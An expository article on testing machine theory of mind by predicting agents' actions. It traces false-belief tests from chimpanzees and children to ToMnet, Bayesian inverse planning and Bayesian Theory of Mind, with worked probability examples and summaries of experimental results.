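# Testing machine theory of mind by predicting agents' actions: ToMnet and Bayesian inverse planning

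## Theory of mind and why predicted actions are used to test it

Theory of mind is the ability to attribute mental states, such as beliefs, desires and intentions, to others. For example, someone who sees a neighbour patting her pockets on the doorstep supposes that she wants to get in and does not know where her key is, and expects her to try her bag next. Psychologists have studied this ability in apes and children since the late 1970s, and computer scientists have more recently tried to build it into machines. One way to test a machine for theory of mind is to show it an agent's behaviour and score its predictions of what the agent does next. Researchers have built two main kinds of predictor for such tests. Bayesian inverse planning uses a hand-written model of rational action to infer the goals and beliefs that would explain an agent's actions. ToMnet, a neural network introduced in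 2018, learns to predict agents from examples of their behaviour. The tests used for both derive from experiments on animals and small children.

### From Sarah the chimpanzee to Sally and Anne

The term comes from the psychologists Premack and Woodruff (1978), who asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. By their definition, an individual has one if he "imputes mental states to himself and others". They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because imputing them can help predict behaviour.

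Premack and Woodruff showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, short videotapes of a man in a cage trying to get at bananas. In one tape the bananas hung too high, and in the others they lay outside the bars. A box was in the way in two of those tapes, and in one of the two it had cement blocks on it. The trainer paused each tape near its end, gave Sarah two photographs, one of which showed a solution, and left the room to avoid giving away the answer. She picked the solution in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the tape with the cement blocks. Premack and Woodruff interpreted her choices to mean that she took the man to want the bananas and to know how to get them. They admitted that this first experiment could not rule out other explanations. Sarah had climbed on things to reach her own ceiling, so she might have just completed a familiar sequence. Or she might have chosen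 what she would do in the man's place, in which case her choices should not depend on who the man was.

Several philosophers replied in the same journal. *Knowledge before Belief*, by Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues, traces the field's long attention to false beliefs to three of them, Jonathan Bennett, Daniel Dennett and Gilbert Harman. Dennett (1978), in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, and others pointed out that correctly predicting what another individual will do is not enough to show an understanding of that individual's mind. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, illustrate the argument. Suppose A knows that there is chocolate in the basket and sees B hunting for food. A may correctly expect B to look in the basket simply because the chocolate is there, without considering what B believes. Predictions based on B's beliefs and predictions based on the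 world itself are the same as long as B's beliefs are true, but differ when B is mistaken. Ignorance is less useful to the experimenter, because someone who has no idea where the chocolate is may look anywhere, including the right place. Bennett (1978), in *Commentary on three papers about animal cognition*, suggested practical tests along these lines, such as letting the chimpanzee see somebody turn the key while the man is not looking, or sneak the box away from behind a screen.

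In 1983 the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this into a test for children. According to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, children aged three to nine watched a character put an object in one place, then saw it moved to another while the character was away. Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith simplified the story in 1985 for use with autistic children, and their version, the Sally-Anne test, became the standard. Sally leaves her chocolate in a basket and goes out, and Anne moves it to a box. Experimenters ask the child where Sally will look when she comes back. They also ask where the chocolate really is and where it was at the beginning. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind*, explain that these control questions guard against a child who has lost track of the story and answers correctly by luck.

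Four-year-olds tend to pass. Younger children typically answer with the place where the object really is, and Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2023) report that replications and meta-analyses support this finding. A child who was merely confused might name the basket about half the time, but these children lean towards the box. Dennett's argument gives reason to expect that answer from somebody who predicts Sally's actions from the actual state of the world.

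Failing the false-belief test does not show that three-year-olds lack a theory of mind. Bloom and German point out that the test also requires a child to follow two characters, remember two locations, and understand that the question is where Sally *will* look, not where she should. They also describe a task that doesn't involve anyone's beliefs. An experimenter puts a marble in a box, hides the box and a basket behind a screen, and then moves a second marble from a replica box to a replica basket in front of the screen. Three-year-olds also fail when asked where the marble behind the screen is. Bloom and German conclude that passing a false-belief test is informative, but failing it may not be. Phillips and colleagues object that the test has drawn attention away from the attribution of knowledge, which they find is more basic and appears earlier in childhood. They grant that false beliefs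 are convenient for experimenters. Because a belief, unlike knowledge, can be false, an experimenter can use it to check whether a subject keeps track of another mind separately from its own picture of the world.

### Predicting an action and naming a belief

Most experimenters end the Sally-Anne test by asking where Sally will look for the chocolate, but some ask where she thinks it is. Asking what she thinks tests the belief more directly, but it requires a subject who understands the word "think" and can reply, which rules out infants, apes and networks that output only numbers. Predictions of Sally's action can be tested without words, because a subject may show what it expects by where it looks or what it does to prepare. According to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an episode of the podcast Neurodiving with Daniel Dennett as a guest, Dennett got the idea of testing for false belief from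 a puppet show he watched in 1964, and he held from the start that verbal questions would make the results impossible to interpret. He wanted experimenters to watch for spontaneous behaviour, such as laughter. Psychologists adopted the test but mostly did not follow this advice.

In a 1996 study by O'Neill, which Bloom and German describe, two-year-olds saw someone put an attractive toy on a high shelf while a parent was either in the room or out of it. When the children later wanted help getting the toy down, they named it and pointed to its place more often if the parent had been out. Thirty years after the research with the chimpanzee Sarah, Call and Tomasello (2008) concluded that chimpanzees understand what others want, see and know, but found no evidence that they understand false beliefs. Kano et al. (2019) then tracked apes' eyes during a video in which an actor saw an object go under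 one of two boxes and went behind a barrier. While he was there, the object moved to another place and then left the scene. Some of the apes had learned from their own experience that such a barrier is opaque, and only those apes looked ahead to the box where the actor would mistakenly search. All the apes saw the same video, so the footage alone cannot explain the difference. The matter is still not settled, and Phillips and colleagues interpret the primate evidence as a whole as showing that primates attribute knowledge but not belief.

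Predicted actions are also easier to score than answers about beliefs, because an experimenter can observe where Sally goes but not what she believes. To score answers about beliefs, the experimenter must first establish what the agent believed in each case, usually by designing the agent or the story to make the belief clear. Scoring predicted actions requires only a recording of what the agent did.

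Bennett noted that when Sarah picked a photograph, it was unclear whether she took her task to be predicting what the man would do or choosing what she would like to see. He proposed using coordination games, in which the chimpanzee's best move depends on what the other player is about to do, so that her move reveals her prediction. This problem doesn't arise with a neural network, because its designers decide what its output represents.

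A drawback of asking about actions is that a belief alone does not predict any. Sally goes to the basket because she thinks the chocolate is there and because she wants it. If she had lost her appetite, she could hold the same belief and not go. Bennett's general rule is that nobody can infer an animal's beliefs from its behaviour without assuming some desire, or its desires without assuming some belief. To predict Sally's search, then, a subject has to combine a belief with a desire, unless it can get the answer without either. How far such shortcuts explain success has long been disputed.

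### Observers and agents on a grid

To test theory of mind in machines, researchers need a setup in which they can state exactly who sees what. They usually use the terms from *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced ToMnet. The *observer* is the system under test. It watches an *agent*, which may be a person, an animal or a program, and predicts what the agent will do.

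Suppose an agent is in a grid of one row and seven columns, and it wants a blue object in column 1 rather than a red one in column 7. It has five possible actions: up, down, left, right and stay. The *state* is the position of everything in the grid, including the agent. From column 4, "left" moves the agent to column 3, while "up" leaves it in place because there is a wall. A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of the states, the actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the rewards the agent gets. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. In an MDP the agent sees the whole state. Its *policy* is the rule, possibly random, by which it picks an action in each state, written π(*a* | *s*) for the probability of action *a* in state *s*. The *trajectory* is the resulting sequence of states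 and actions, here "column 4, left; column 3, left" and so on until the agent reaches the blue object.

Now suppose that the agent can see only two columns to either side. The problem is then a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent observes only part of the state and must act on that observation and whatever it remembers. The agent starts in column 3, where it can see the blue object in column 1, but the rules require it to visit column 4 before it collects anything. Once it gets there, the experimenter swaps the two objects. The agent can't see either end of the row from column 4, so it steps left, towards where it last saw the blue object. An agent in the same column with the same goal would step right if it could see the whole row.

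The observer in Rabinowitz and colleagues' experiments sees every state and action, including the swap. It can therefore have more information about the world than the agent does, as the child knows more than Sally, and it has to allow for that. It has no access to the agent's rewards or policy and must rely on what the agent has done so far. Rabinowitz and colleagues also depart from textbook practice by attaching the rewards and the field of view to the agent instead of the grid. They can then put several agents with different rewards and fields of view in the same maze, and the observer has to work out which agent has which.

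### Three kinds of score

The most direct score is the probability that the observer gave to the action the agent took next. Suppose that, after the swap, one observer gives 0.8 to "left" and 0.05 to each of the other four actions. If the agent steps left, that observer scores 0.8. An observer that predicted from the actual state of the world, and gave 0.8 to "right", scores 0.05, and one that gave all five actions equal probability scores 0.2. Over many steps, researchers often average the logarithm of the probability instead, because averaging the plain probabilities rewards overconfidence. If an agent goes left 60% of the time and right 40%, an observer that always gives "left" a probability of 1 averages 0.6, while one that gives the true probabilities averages only 0.52. With logarithms, the observer that gives the true probabilities scores best. Under either method, randomness in an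 agent's actions limits how well any observer can score, so Rabinowitz and colleagues compared their network's results on randomly acting agents with those of an ideal statistical predictor.

A coarser score is how often the observer correctly predicts which object the agent will finally take. With four equally likely objects, a blind guess is right a quarter of the time. This score doesn't penalize an observer that predicts the right object but the wrong route, which is often what one wants, since an agent rounding a wall may have to walk away from its goal for a while. But it may not show whether the observer has accounted for a false belief. On the seven-column grid, the mistaken agent steps left, sees the red object in column 1, turns round and walks to the blue one in column 7. The agent with the full view also finishes in column 7. An observer that ignores what the agent can see predicts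 the goal correctly in both cases, and its error shows only in the first step after the swap. The Sally-Anne test likewise depends on where Sally looks *first*.

The third kind of score comes from research on infants. In a violation-of-expectation test, the experimenter shows a scene with a plausible or an implausible ending and measures how long the infant looks, on the assumption that infants look longer at what surprises them. Mao and colleagues note that some researchers consider such measures valid, while others think their reliability and replicability are unproven. A machine's surprise is calculated rather than inferred from gaze, usually as the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the ending. This is about 0.2 for a probability of 0.8 and about 3 for 0.05. The observer passes if its surprise is greater for the implausible ending. Because only the order counts,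 the test suits an observer whose probabilities are badly calibrated, but it also passes a weak observer that assigns 0.21 to the plausible ending and 0.20 to the implausible one.

### The interest for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. A system has to learn what that is, often from people's actions, since few people could write down all their preferences. Rabinowitz and colleagues expect rich models of other agents to be important for this "value alignment". Mao and colleagues describe one formal version, in which a human and a robot work on a task under a shared reward function. The robot, as the observer, has to learn the reward function while the human, as the agent, acts on it.

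Rabinowitz and colleagues say they were also strongly motivated by the opposite case, where the agent is artificial and people need to know what it will do. They proposed training a second system to watch the agent and summarise its behaviour in a form people can understand, which they called "the missing interface between machines and human expectations". This would leave the agent unchanged, whereas the obvious remedy is to redesign it so that its internal states become readable.

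## Inferring goals by inverse planning

Bennett's rule was that inferring an agent's desires from its behaviour requires assuming something about its beliefs. The simplest assumption is that the agent believes whatever is true, so the observer only has to infer its goal. In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) built a model observer on this assumption and compared its inferences with those of people who watched the same animations. Inferring which goals would make an agent's actions sensible is called *inverse planning* because it reverses planning, which starts with a goal and finds actions to achieve it.

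Inferring a goal from actions is harder than predicting actions from a goal, because many goals fit the same actions. Baker and colleagues give the example of a woman who is walking along a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. She may have changed her mind about where to go, she may only have come to post a letter, or she may just be erratic. An observer cannot deduce which, but it can calculate how probable her movements would be for each goal and combine that with how probable each goal was beforehand.

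### From a planner to a forecast

The observer starts with an MDP of the scene. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, the agent can stay where it is or move to any of the eight neighbouring squares that no wall blocks. The penalty is 1 for a straight step or for standing still, and √2 for a diagonal step. Penalties stop when the agent reaches its goal. Because waiting is also penalised, a perfectly rational agent takes the shortest path.

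Few agents are perfectly rational, so the observer assumes only that better actions are more probable. For each action *a* open to the agent in state *s*, a planner calculates a value *Q*(*s*, *a*), which is minus the total cost the agent can expect to pay on the way to its goal if it begins with that action. *Softmax choice* turns these values into probabilities:

P(*a* | *s*, goal, environment) = exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ exp(β *Q*(*s*, *a*′))

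The sum runs over all the actions *a*′ available in that state. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best one. At β = 0 all actions are equally probable, and as β grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. The relative probability of two actions depends only on the difference in their values. An action whose value is 1 lower than another's is less probable by a factor of e^β, which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 7.4 at β = 2, so larger mistakes are rarer than small ones. However, softmax choice models every mistake as random, so it doesn't account for an agent that goes wrong in the same way each time.

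Multiplying the probabilities of the single steps gives P(actions | goal, environment), the probability that an agent with that goal would have produced the whole trajectory. Bayes' rule then turns this round:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

The last factor is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the agent moved. The left-hand side is the *posterior*, the probability of the goal given the agent's movements. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every goal and scales the results to add up to 1.

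To forecast the next action, the observer runs the planner again for each goal and averages the results, weighting each by the posterior:

P(next action | actions, environment) = Σ P(next action | goal, environment) × P(goal | actions, environment)

The sum runs over the goals, and the resulting forecast is called the *posterior predictive*. Because it averages over the goals, it reflects the observer's uncertainty about which goal the agent has. An observer that predicted from only the most probable goal would be overconfident when it had little evidence.

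### A corridor with two goals

Suppose an agent starts in cell 3 of a corridor of seven cells, numbered 0 to 6, with goal A in cell 0 and goal B in cell 6. The agent can step left or right, and each step has a reward of −1. The observer initially considers the two goals equally probable, and β is 1.

If the agent wants B, setting off to the right costs it 3 in all. Setting off to the left costs 5, because it must then make up the lost ground. The difference is 2, so the agent steps right with probability 1 / (1 + e^−2) ≈ 0.881 and left with probability 0.119. The difference is also 2 in every other cell between the goals, so the same figures hold along the whole corridor. For an agent that wants A, they change places. (The example is a little simpler than the published models. Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, the forerunner of the 2009 paper,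 also let the agent stand still and counted the cost of the slips it was likely to make later on.)

Now the agent steps right twice, to cell 5. An agent that wants B does this with probability 0.881 × 0.881 ≈ 0.776, and one that wants A with probability 0.119 × 0.119 ≈ 0.014. The posterior probability of B is 0.776 / (0.776 + 0.014) ≈ 0.982. The predicted probability of another step right is 0.982 × 0.881 + 0.018 × 0.119 ≈ 0.87. Even if the observer were certain of B, this probability would be only 0.88, because an agent that wants B sometimes steps left.

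A lower β weakens the forecast because the agent's past steps are poorer evidence of its goal, and its goal is less useful for predicting its next step.

| β | Probability of a step towards the goal | P(B) after two steps right | Forecast of a third step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.98 | over 0.99 | 0.98 |

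A much simpler observer, which predicts that the agent will repeat its last step with probability 0.87, would do as well here. It has no goals, costs or planner, yet after two steps right it makes the same prediction as the inverse planner at β = 1, so scoring the third step cannot distinguish the two. A useful test has to include a situation in which their predictions differ. For example, an experimenter could put the agent back in cell 3 and swap the two goals while the agent watches. The inverse planner still gives B a probability of 0.98, so it now gives 0.87 to a step *left*, while the simpler observer still predicts a step right.

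### Fixed goals, changing goals and errands

The equations do not specify what form a goal takes, so Baker and colleagues compared three models, each with a different prior over goals. In M1, the agent keeps one goal until it reaches it. Under this model, the only explanation for the woman turning round is that she walks erratically, with a low β. In M2, the agent may change its goal after any action, with a probability set by a parameter γ, so the woman may have changed her mind. In M3, the agent may have a subgoal to visit on the way to its final goal, with a prior probability κ, so she may have had a letter to post. M2 reduces to M1 when γ is zero, and M3 reduces to M1 when κ is zero.

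Baker and colleagues also included a rule of thumb, H, by which the agent's goal is probably the object it has just moved towards. Psychologists had proposed similar rules to explain how people recognise purposeful motion. Baker and colleagues wrote H as the extreme case of M2, in which the agent may pick any goal again after every action, so only the last step is evidence of its current goal.

These assumptions can give very different results in the corridor. Suppose the agent steps right, right and then left, again with β = 1. M1 gives every step the same weight, so the step left cancels one of the steps right, and P(B) is 0.88. If the agent instead has a one-in-four chance of switching to the other goal after each step, P(B) drops to 0.26, because a change of goal is now a more likely explanation for the step left than a mistake. Under H, P(B) is 0.12.

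### Guessing where an alien is going

Baker and colleagues tested how closely the four models matched people's judgments in three experiments. They used cross-validation, which checks a model on data not used to fit it, so that M2 and M3 would not score higher just because they have an extra parameter. Each figure below is a correlation, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Experiment 1: current goal | Experiment 2: earlier goal | Experiment 3: future path |
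|---|---|---|---|
| M1, fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| M2, changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| M3, subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| H, last movement | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In Experiment 1, sixteen people watched a dot move through a maze 17 squares wide and 9 high. They were told that the dot was a member of an intelligent alien species. Letters marked three possible goals: A in the upper right corner, B in the lower right corner, and C in one of four places. A wall extended up from the bottom edge, and in some mazes it had a gap. Each of the 99 animations paused before the dot reached a goal, and the participants picked the most likely goal and rated how likely the other two were compared with it.

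H comes within 0.01 of M2 because the two models make similar predictions for most of the stimuli. A dot that takes the shortest path to a letter is usually also moving towards that letter at the moment of the pause. The exceptions include some of the mazes with a gap in the wall, where the dot goes round the end of the wall instead of through the gap. By step 10, its latest movement is equally consistent with A and B as the goal, so H rates them about equally likely. The participants rated A nearly twice as likely as B, presumably because an agent on its way to B would have taken the short cut through the gap. M1, M2 and M3 all reproduce this preference because they use the whole path.

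At step 11 in one of these mazes, the dot turns clearly towards B. The participants switched to B at once, and so do M2 and H, while M3 shifts only weakly and M1 still favours A. Only M2 matches people at both steps 10 and 11, because it uses the earlier detour as evidence but can discard that evidence when the dot's goal seems to have changed. In the gap mazes, these two steps account for all of H's large errors and most of those of M1 and M3. The overall difference between M2 and H is statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), but it gives little indication of this pattern, which a test with only a few such trials could easily have missed.

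Experiment 2 used 95 stimuli and another sixteen people. The experimenters showed them a whole path, then marked an earlier point on it and asked which goal the alien "had in mind" there. M1 and M3 did badly because both keep the overall plan fixed from beginning to end. Their predictions are therefore the same wherever the mark is, but people's answers varied along the path. M2 again did better than H. It matched people best with β at 0.5, compared with 2 in Experiment 1, so people seemed to expect a more erratic agent. Baker and colleagues suggest that their instructions may have contributed, since they had told these participants that scientists were not sure how the aliens decided where to go.

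These correlations are weak evidence about the value of β. In *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning*, an earlier report on the first two tasks, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2007) tested the changing-goal model, there called M3, with values of β from 0.25 to 4 and several rates of goal change. In the first task, the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.98. In the corridor, increasing β over the same range would raise the predicted probability of a third step right from 0.56 to over 0.99. A correlation depends on whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a model can correlate well with people's judgments even when its probabilities are far too moderate or too extreme.

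These experiments also differ from a test of a machine observer. The researchers drew the paths themselves and scored the models against people's judgments of the dot's goal, rather than against what the dot did next. A high score in Experiments 1 and 2 therefore supports inverse planning as a theory of how people judge such scenes, but does not show whether it predicts agents well.

### Predicting the path from a new starting point

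Experiment 3 was about future actions. Baker and colleagues had tried the idea in their earlier paper with sixteen people, who watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese from four starting points in turn. In one condition, the mouse always ran more or less directly to the cheese, while in the other it always ran first to an unmarked spot in the middle of the box. The first run was the same in both conditions and passed through that spot. After each run, the participants saw two possible paths from a new starting point, one direct and one through the spot, and rated which the mouse would take. At first, the ratings in both conditions favoured the direct path. In the second condition, they moved further towards the indirect path with every run.

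Baker and colleagues extended this in 2009 to 23 people and eight conditions. An alien moved in a maze with one visible goal. The conditions varied whether the alien's example paths were direct or indirect, whether there was a wall, and whether the possible subgoal was near the goal or far from it. Each condition had four trials. In each trial, participants saw one more example path, with the earlier ones still on the screen, and then rated two paths from a new starting point on a nine-point scale. As with the mouse, one path led straight to the goal and the other went through the possible subgoal.

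The wall made it possible to show similar detours with and without a good reason for them. In one pair of conditions, the alien started across the wall from its goal and had to go round the end. All its paths went through the same square, but the wall explained this, and participants predicted a direct path next time. In another pair, the alien mostly started on the same side as its goal and still went out of its way to visit the square. Participants came to expect this detour again, more strongly with each example. They also expected a detour, though less strongly, when there was no wall and the alien kept bending its path through one spot. They expected one least when the paths were direct and had no spot in common. Participants expected another detour more strongly after seeing long detours than after seeing short ones.

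A planner that represents walls reproduces this pattern, provided it allows for subgoals. M1 predicts the direct path whatever the alien has done before, so its correlation is about zero. M2 and H had no natural way to carry a goal over from one path to the next, and their correlation was only 0.54 even after Baker and colleagues adapted them to do so. Both models treat each visit to the square as a change of mind by the alien, so they predict further arbitrary changes.

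M3 also has to avoid inferring a subgoal from every small deviation in a path, and its prior prevents this. The subgoal could be in any square, so each square starts with only a small share of κ. Suppose the odds against a given square are initially 67 to 1, and each detour through it is ten times as probable for an agent with a subgoal there as for one that merely slipped. The probability of the subgoal is then about 0.13 after one detour, 0.60 after two and 0.94 after three. Under softmax choice, an agent is less likely to make a long detour by mistake than a short one, so a long detour is stronger evidence of a subgoal.

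M3's correlation of 0.96 with participants' ratings is evidence that people generalise from past behaviour much as the posterior predictive does, at least in small mazes. The correlation confirms the pattern of forecasts across the 32 trials, but it does not establish that the forecasts are right as probabilities, because Baker and colleagues transformed them before comparing them with ratings on a nine-point scale. They took the logarithm of the odds between the two paths, standardised it and passed it through an S-shaped curve. Participants also chose only between two paths that the experimenters had drawn, and did not have to come up with their own.

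Baker and colleagues also ran an analysis that is closer to scoring an observer on its predictions of an agent's actions. For each experiment, they calculated the log probability that each model gave to the complete set of paths, without using people's ratings. In Experiment 1, this was −641.9 for M2, −651.6 for M3, −773.6 for M1 and −778.5 for H (higher is better). H had matched people's judgments about goals almost as well as M2, but it gave the paths the lowest probability of the four models. In Experiment 3, M3 came first with −236.5, ahead of M2 with −294.3. In all three experiments, the model that gave the paths the highest probability also matched people best. They suggest that people infer from behaviour what kind of goal an agent has, as well as which goal it is.

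The researchers gave all the models the cost and effects of each action, and they told participants in a cover story that the dot was an intelligent being with a destination. Outside the laboratory, an observer has to work these things out before inferring a goal.

### Goals without beliefs

Neither of the two main equations has a term for the agent's beliefs, and the planner works from the environment as it really is. Baker and colleagues present this as a special case in which the agent perceives everything, so its beliefs match the facts. They chose it partly because it is much easier to compute, since finding the best plan in a POMDP is intractable in general.

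Such an observer fails whenever a false belief makes the agent act differently than it would if it knew the facts. After the unseen swap on the seven-column grid, the observer predicts that the agent will step right, even if the observer is certain of the agent's goal. It also predicts that Sally will look in the box. No choice of β or prior over goals fixes this. When Sally goes to the basket, the observer has to explain her action as a slip, a change of goal or something else she wants there, so it is also wrong about what she wants.

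Baker and colleagues took this structure from research on infants. *The teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (Csibra and Gergely, 1998) describes an experiment in which babies repeatedly watched a small circle jump over a rectangle to reach a large circle. The experimenters then removed the rectangle. Nine- and twelve-month-olds looked longer when the small circle jumped as before than when it went straight across, although the straight path was new. They seemed to expect the shortest route that the obstacles allowed. Baker and colleagues report that babies who had first seen the same curved path with no obstacle looked equally long at both paths. Their model gave a similar result. When there had been an obstacle, it assigned the curved path a much lower probability than the straight one. When there had been none, the difference was small, because the earlier curved paths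 suggested a subgoal.

Csibra and Gergely argue that the babies need not have attributed any thoughts to the circle. They could have related only the action, the obstacles and the state in which the action ends, all of which are in the world. Csibra and Gergely call this way of interpreting behaviour the *teleological stance*. It rests on a principle of rational action, by which an action counts as explained if it is the most sensible way to reach the end state in the circumstances. In their example of the chicken that crossed the road, the teleological explanation "to get to the other side" cites a future state of affairs, whereas "it wanted to be on the other side" cites a desire that the chicken already had. The teleological stance fails when somebody acts on a false belief or pretends. Csibra and Gergely propose that children learn to handle these cases by replacing the real world with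 a fictional one, which they attribute to the agent's mind, and applying the same principle of rational action.

They acknowledge that the evidence also fits a rival view, that babies attribute desires or use a short cut that presupposes a theory of mind, and they suggest a test that nobody had yet run. If teleological reasoning is separate from mind-reading, autistic children who have trouble with false beliefs should still understand goal-directed action in these animations. Gergely and Csibra (2003), in *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, continued to call the early system non-mentalistic. Juvrud and Gredebäck (2020), in *The teleological stance*, report that its assumptions of rationality have been a major point of contention. According to *Goals and targets*, infants' sensitivity to others' actions can also appear different depending on whether researchers measure how long they look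 at a new event, how their pupils widen, or where they look in advance. Longer looking at a surprising path is therefore weak evidence that a baby would have predicted the right one.

The same dispute applies to the inverse planner. Its goal variable can be read as a desire in the agent's mind or as the end state towards which the behaviour is efficient, and the equations are the same either way. M2 gives some support to the first reading, because it allows the goal to change while everything in the maze stays the same. By Premack and Woodruff's definition, an observer that attributes desires has at least part of a theory of mind. But the inverse planner cannot represent the agent as mistaken. "Goal inference", the term Baker and colleagues often use, is a more accurate name for what these models do. To go further, a model needs a separate variable for what the agent believes. *Rational quantitative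 attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes a model with such a variable, which infers what an agent believes, wants and perceives from the way it moves.

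## Inferring beliefs, desires and perceptions together

Bayesian Theory of Mind (BToM) is the model with a separate variable for belief. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) introduced an early version in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, using the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. He probably wanted a book and thought the library was open. But he may have been almost sure it was closed and needed the book badly enough to try anyway. If he is carrying a book that is due tomorrow, he may have known the library was closed and come to use the night drop box. A strong desire for a book and a weak belief that the library is open can produce the same walk as a weak desire and a strong belief, so an observer has to infer belief and desire together.

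### The student and the food trucks

Most of the evidence for BToM comes from animations of a hungry student looking for lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. In one animation, the student can see the Korean truck in the near spot from his office, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and round the building, finds the Lebanese truck there, turns back and eats at the Korean one.

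People who watch this conclude that the student likes Mexican food best, Korean second and Lebanese least, and that he set out thinking the Mexican truck was probably behind the building. He passed the Korean truck, so he was hoping for something better. That wasn't Lebanese food, since he left that truck when he saw it, so he must have been hoping for the Mexican truck, although it never appears in the scene. A planner that works from the real environment cannot produce this inference, because the Mexican truck is absent there and the planner would send the student straight to one of the other two.

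An observer can also use the student's actions to infer facts about the world. If the observer could not see the far spot, and the student went behind the building and did not return, the observer could conclude that a truck was parked there and that the student liked it better than the Korean one.

### From what the agent sees to what it does

BToM treats the agent as a planner in a POMDP. For a single action, Baker and colleagues write the observer's inference in their 2017 paper as follows:

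P(beliefs, desire, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | new belief, desire) × P(new belief | percept, old belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(old belief, desire, situation)

The last factor is the prior, and the other three make up the likelihood.

P(percept | situation) describes what the agent can see from where it stands, which is everything in its line of sight in all directions. This factor separates the agent's information from the observer's. The observer can see the Lebanese truck from the start, but the student can't see it until he rounds the building.

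P(new belief | percept, old belief) describes how the agent learns. Its belief is a set of probabilities, one for each possible world, and it updates them by Bayes' rule. Suppose the student starts with a probability of 0.7 that the far spot holds the Mexican truck, 0.2 for the Lebanese truck and 0.1 for nothing. While the building blocks his view, all three worlds look the same to him and his belief does not change. When the Lebanese truck comes into view, its probability rises to 1. (The 2011 version also allows a small chance that the agent overlooks something in plain sight.)

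The planner gives P(action | new belief, desire). A desire is a set of rewards, one for eating at each truck, and every step carries a small penalty. Softmax choice again makes better actions more probable, but they are now judged by the agent's own beliefs. The planner also accounts for what the agent may learn on the way, so the model needs no separate rule for curiosity. Baker and colleagues give the example of a window in the wall that the student could look through but not climb through. If the window were closer than the corner of the building, the model would in some cases predict that he goes there first.

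For a longer path, the observer repeats the calculation at every step, carrying the agent's belief forward and assuming that the desire stays the same. To predict the next action, it can use the posterior predictive as before, averaging over combinations of belief and desire instead of over goals alone. This method also correctly predicts that Sally will go to the basket, because her percepts don't include Anne's move and the planner works from her old belief.

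In a simplified calculation, the less confident the student is of finding the Mexican truck, the more he must prefer Mexican food for the walk to be worthwhile. Suppose he is standing beside the Korean truck, the far spot is five steps away, and each step reduces his reward by 1. If the Mexican truck is not there, he will come back. Let *p* be the probability he gives to finding it, and *D* the extra reward he would get from Mexican food. The walk there reduces his reward by 5, and there is a probability of 1 − *p* that walking back reduces it by another 5, so going is worthwhile if *pD* is greater than 10 − 5*p*. *D* must therefore be more than about 6.1 at *p* = 0.9, 15 at *p* = 0.5, and 95 at *p* = 0.1.

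Suppose the observer initially considers these three values of *p* equally probable, and does the same for *D* values of 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. If the student makes no mistakes, his walk rules out 7 of the 18 combinations. *D* is at least 20 in all 11 that remain, so the observer is certain that he prefers Mexican food. The observer is much less sure what he believed, because 0.5 and 0.9 each have a probability of 5/11, and 0.1 still has a probability of 1/11. If the far spot is ten steps away instead, the walk rules out 0.1, and 0.9 becomes slightly more probable than 0.5. A longer detour is therefore stronger evidence of a confident belief.

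Baker and colleagues noted in 2011 that people's actions often show directly what they want, but seldom what they believe. For example, a thirsty woman's reaching for a glass shows that she wants it, but shows less directly what she thinks is in it.

### Rating the student's beliefs and desires

In Experiment 1 of the 2017 paper, sixteen people from a participant pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) watched 78 animations of this kind. The animations differed in the student's starting point and path, the shape of the building, and whether there was a second truck. Shading showed which parts of the campus the student could see. After each animation, participants rated on seven-point scales how much the student liked each truck, and how strongly he had believed, before setting out, that the far spot held the Lebanese truck, the Mexican truck or nothing.

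Baker and colleagues analysed 73 of the scenarios. In the other five, the student's route to the far spot was longer than necessary whatever he wanted or believed, so BToM could not explain it as rational. Across the 73, the model's predictions correlated with people's ratings at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. The 2011 paper had reported similar figures, 0.90 and 0.76, for 54 of the scenarios. Both papers describe the same 78 scenarios and a group of participants with the same size and composition, so the later result is probably not a replication. The 2011 analysis included the "irrational" scenarios, which accounted for most of the model's largest errors.

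The model also matches many of the finer patterns in people's judgments. Both draw stronger conclusions when the student has looked at the far spot than when he goes straight to the Korean truck. If he looks and finds the spot empty, both infer that he wanted one of the two missing trucks, but not which one. Some animations stop just as he sees the Lebanese truck and pauses for a single frame, and both treat the pause as weak evidence that he was hoping for something else.

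The correlation of 0.91 for desires mostly reflects agreement between BToM and people about seven types of scenario. The 73 scenarios fall into these types according to which trucks are present and where the student goes. People's ratings of his desires differed between the types but hardly at all within them. Once Baker and colleagues controlled for type, the model's predictions for individual scenarios had no reliable correlation with these ratings (0.07). Ratings of beliefs varied more with the details of the layout, and BToM accounted for a little of that variation, with a correlation of 0.28 after the same control.

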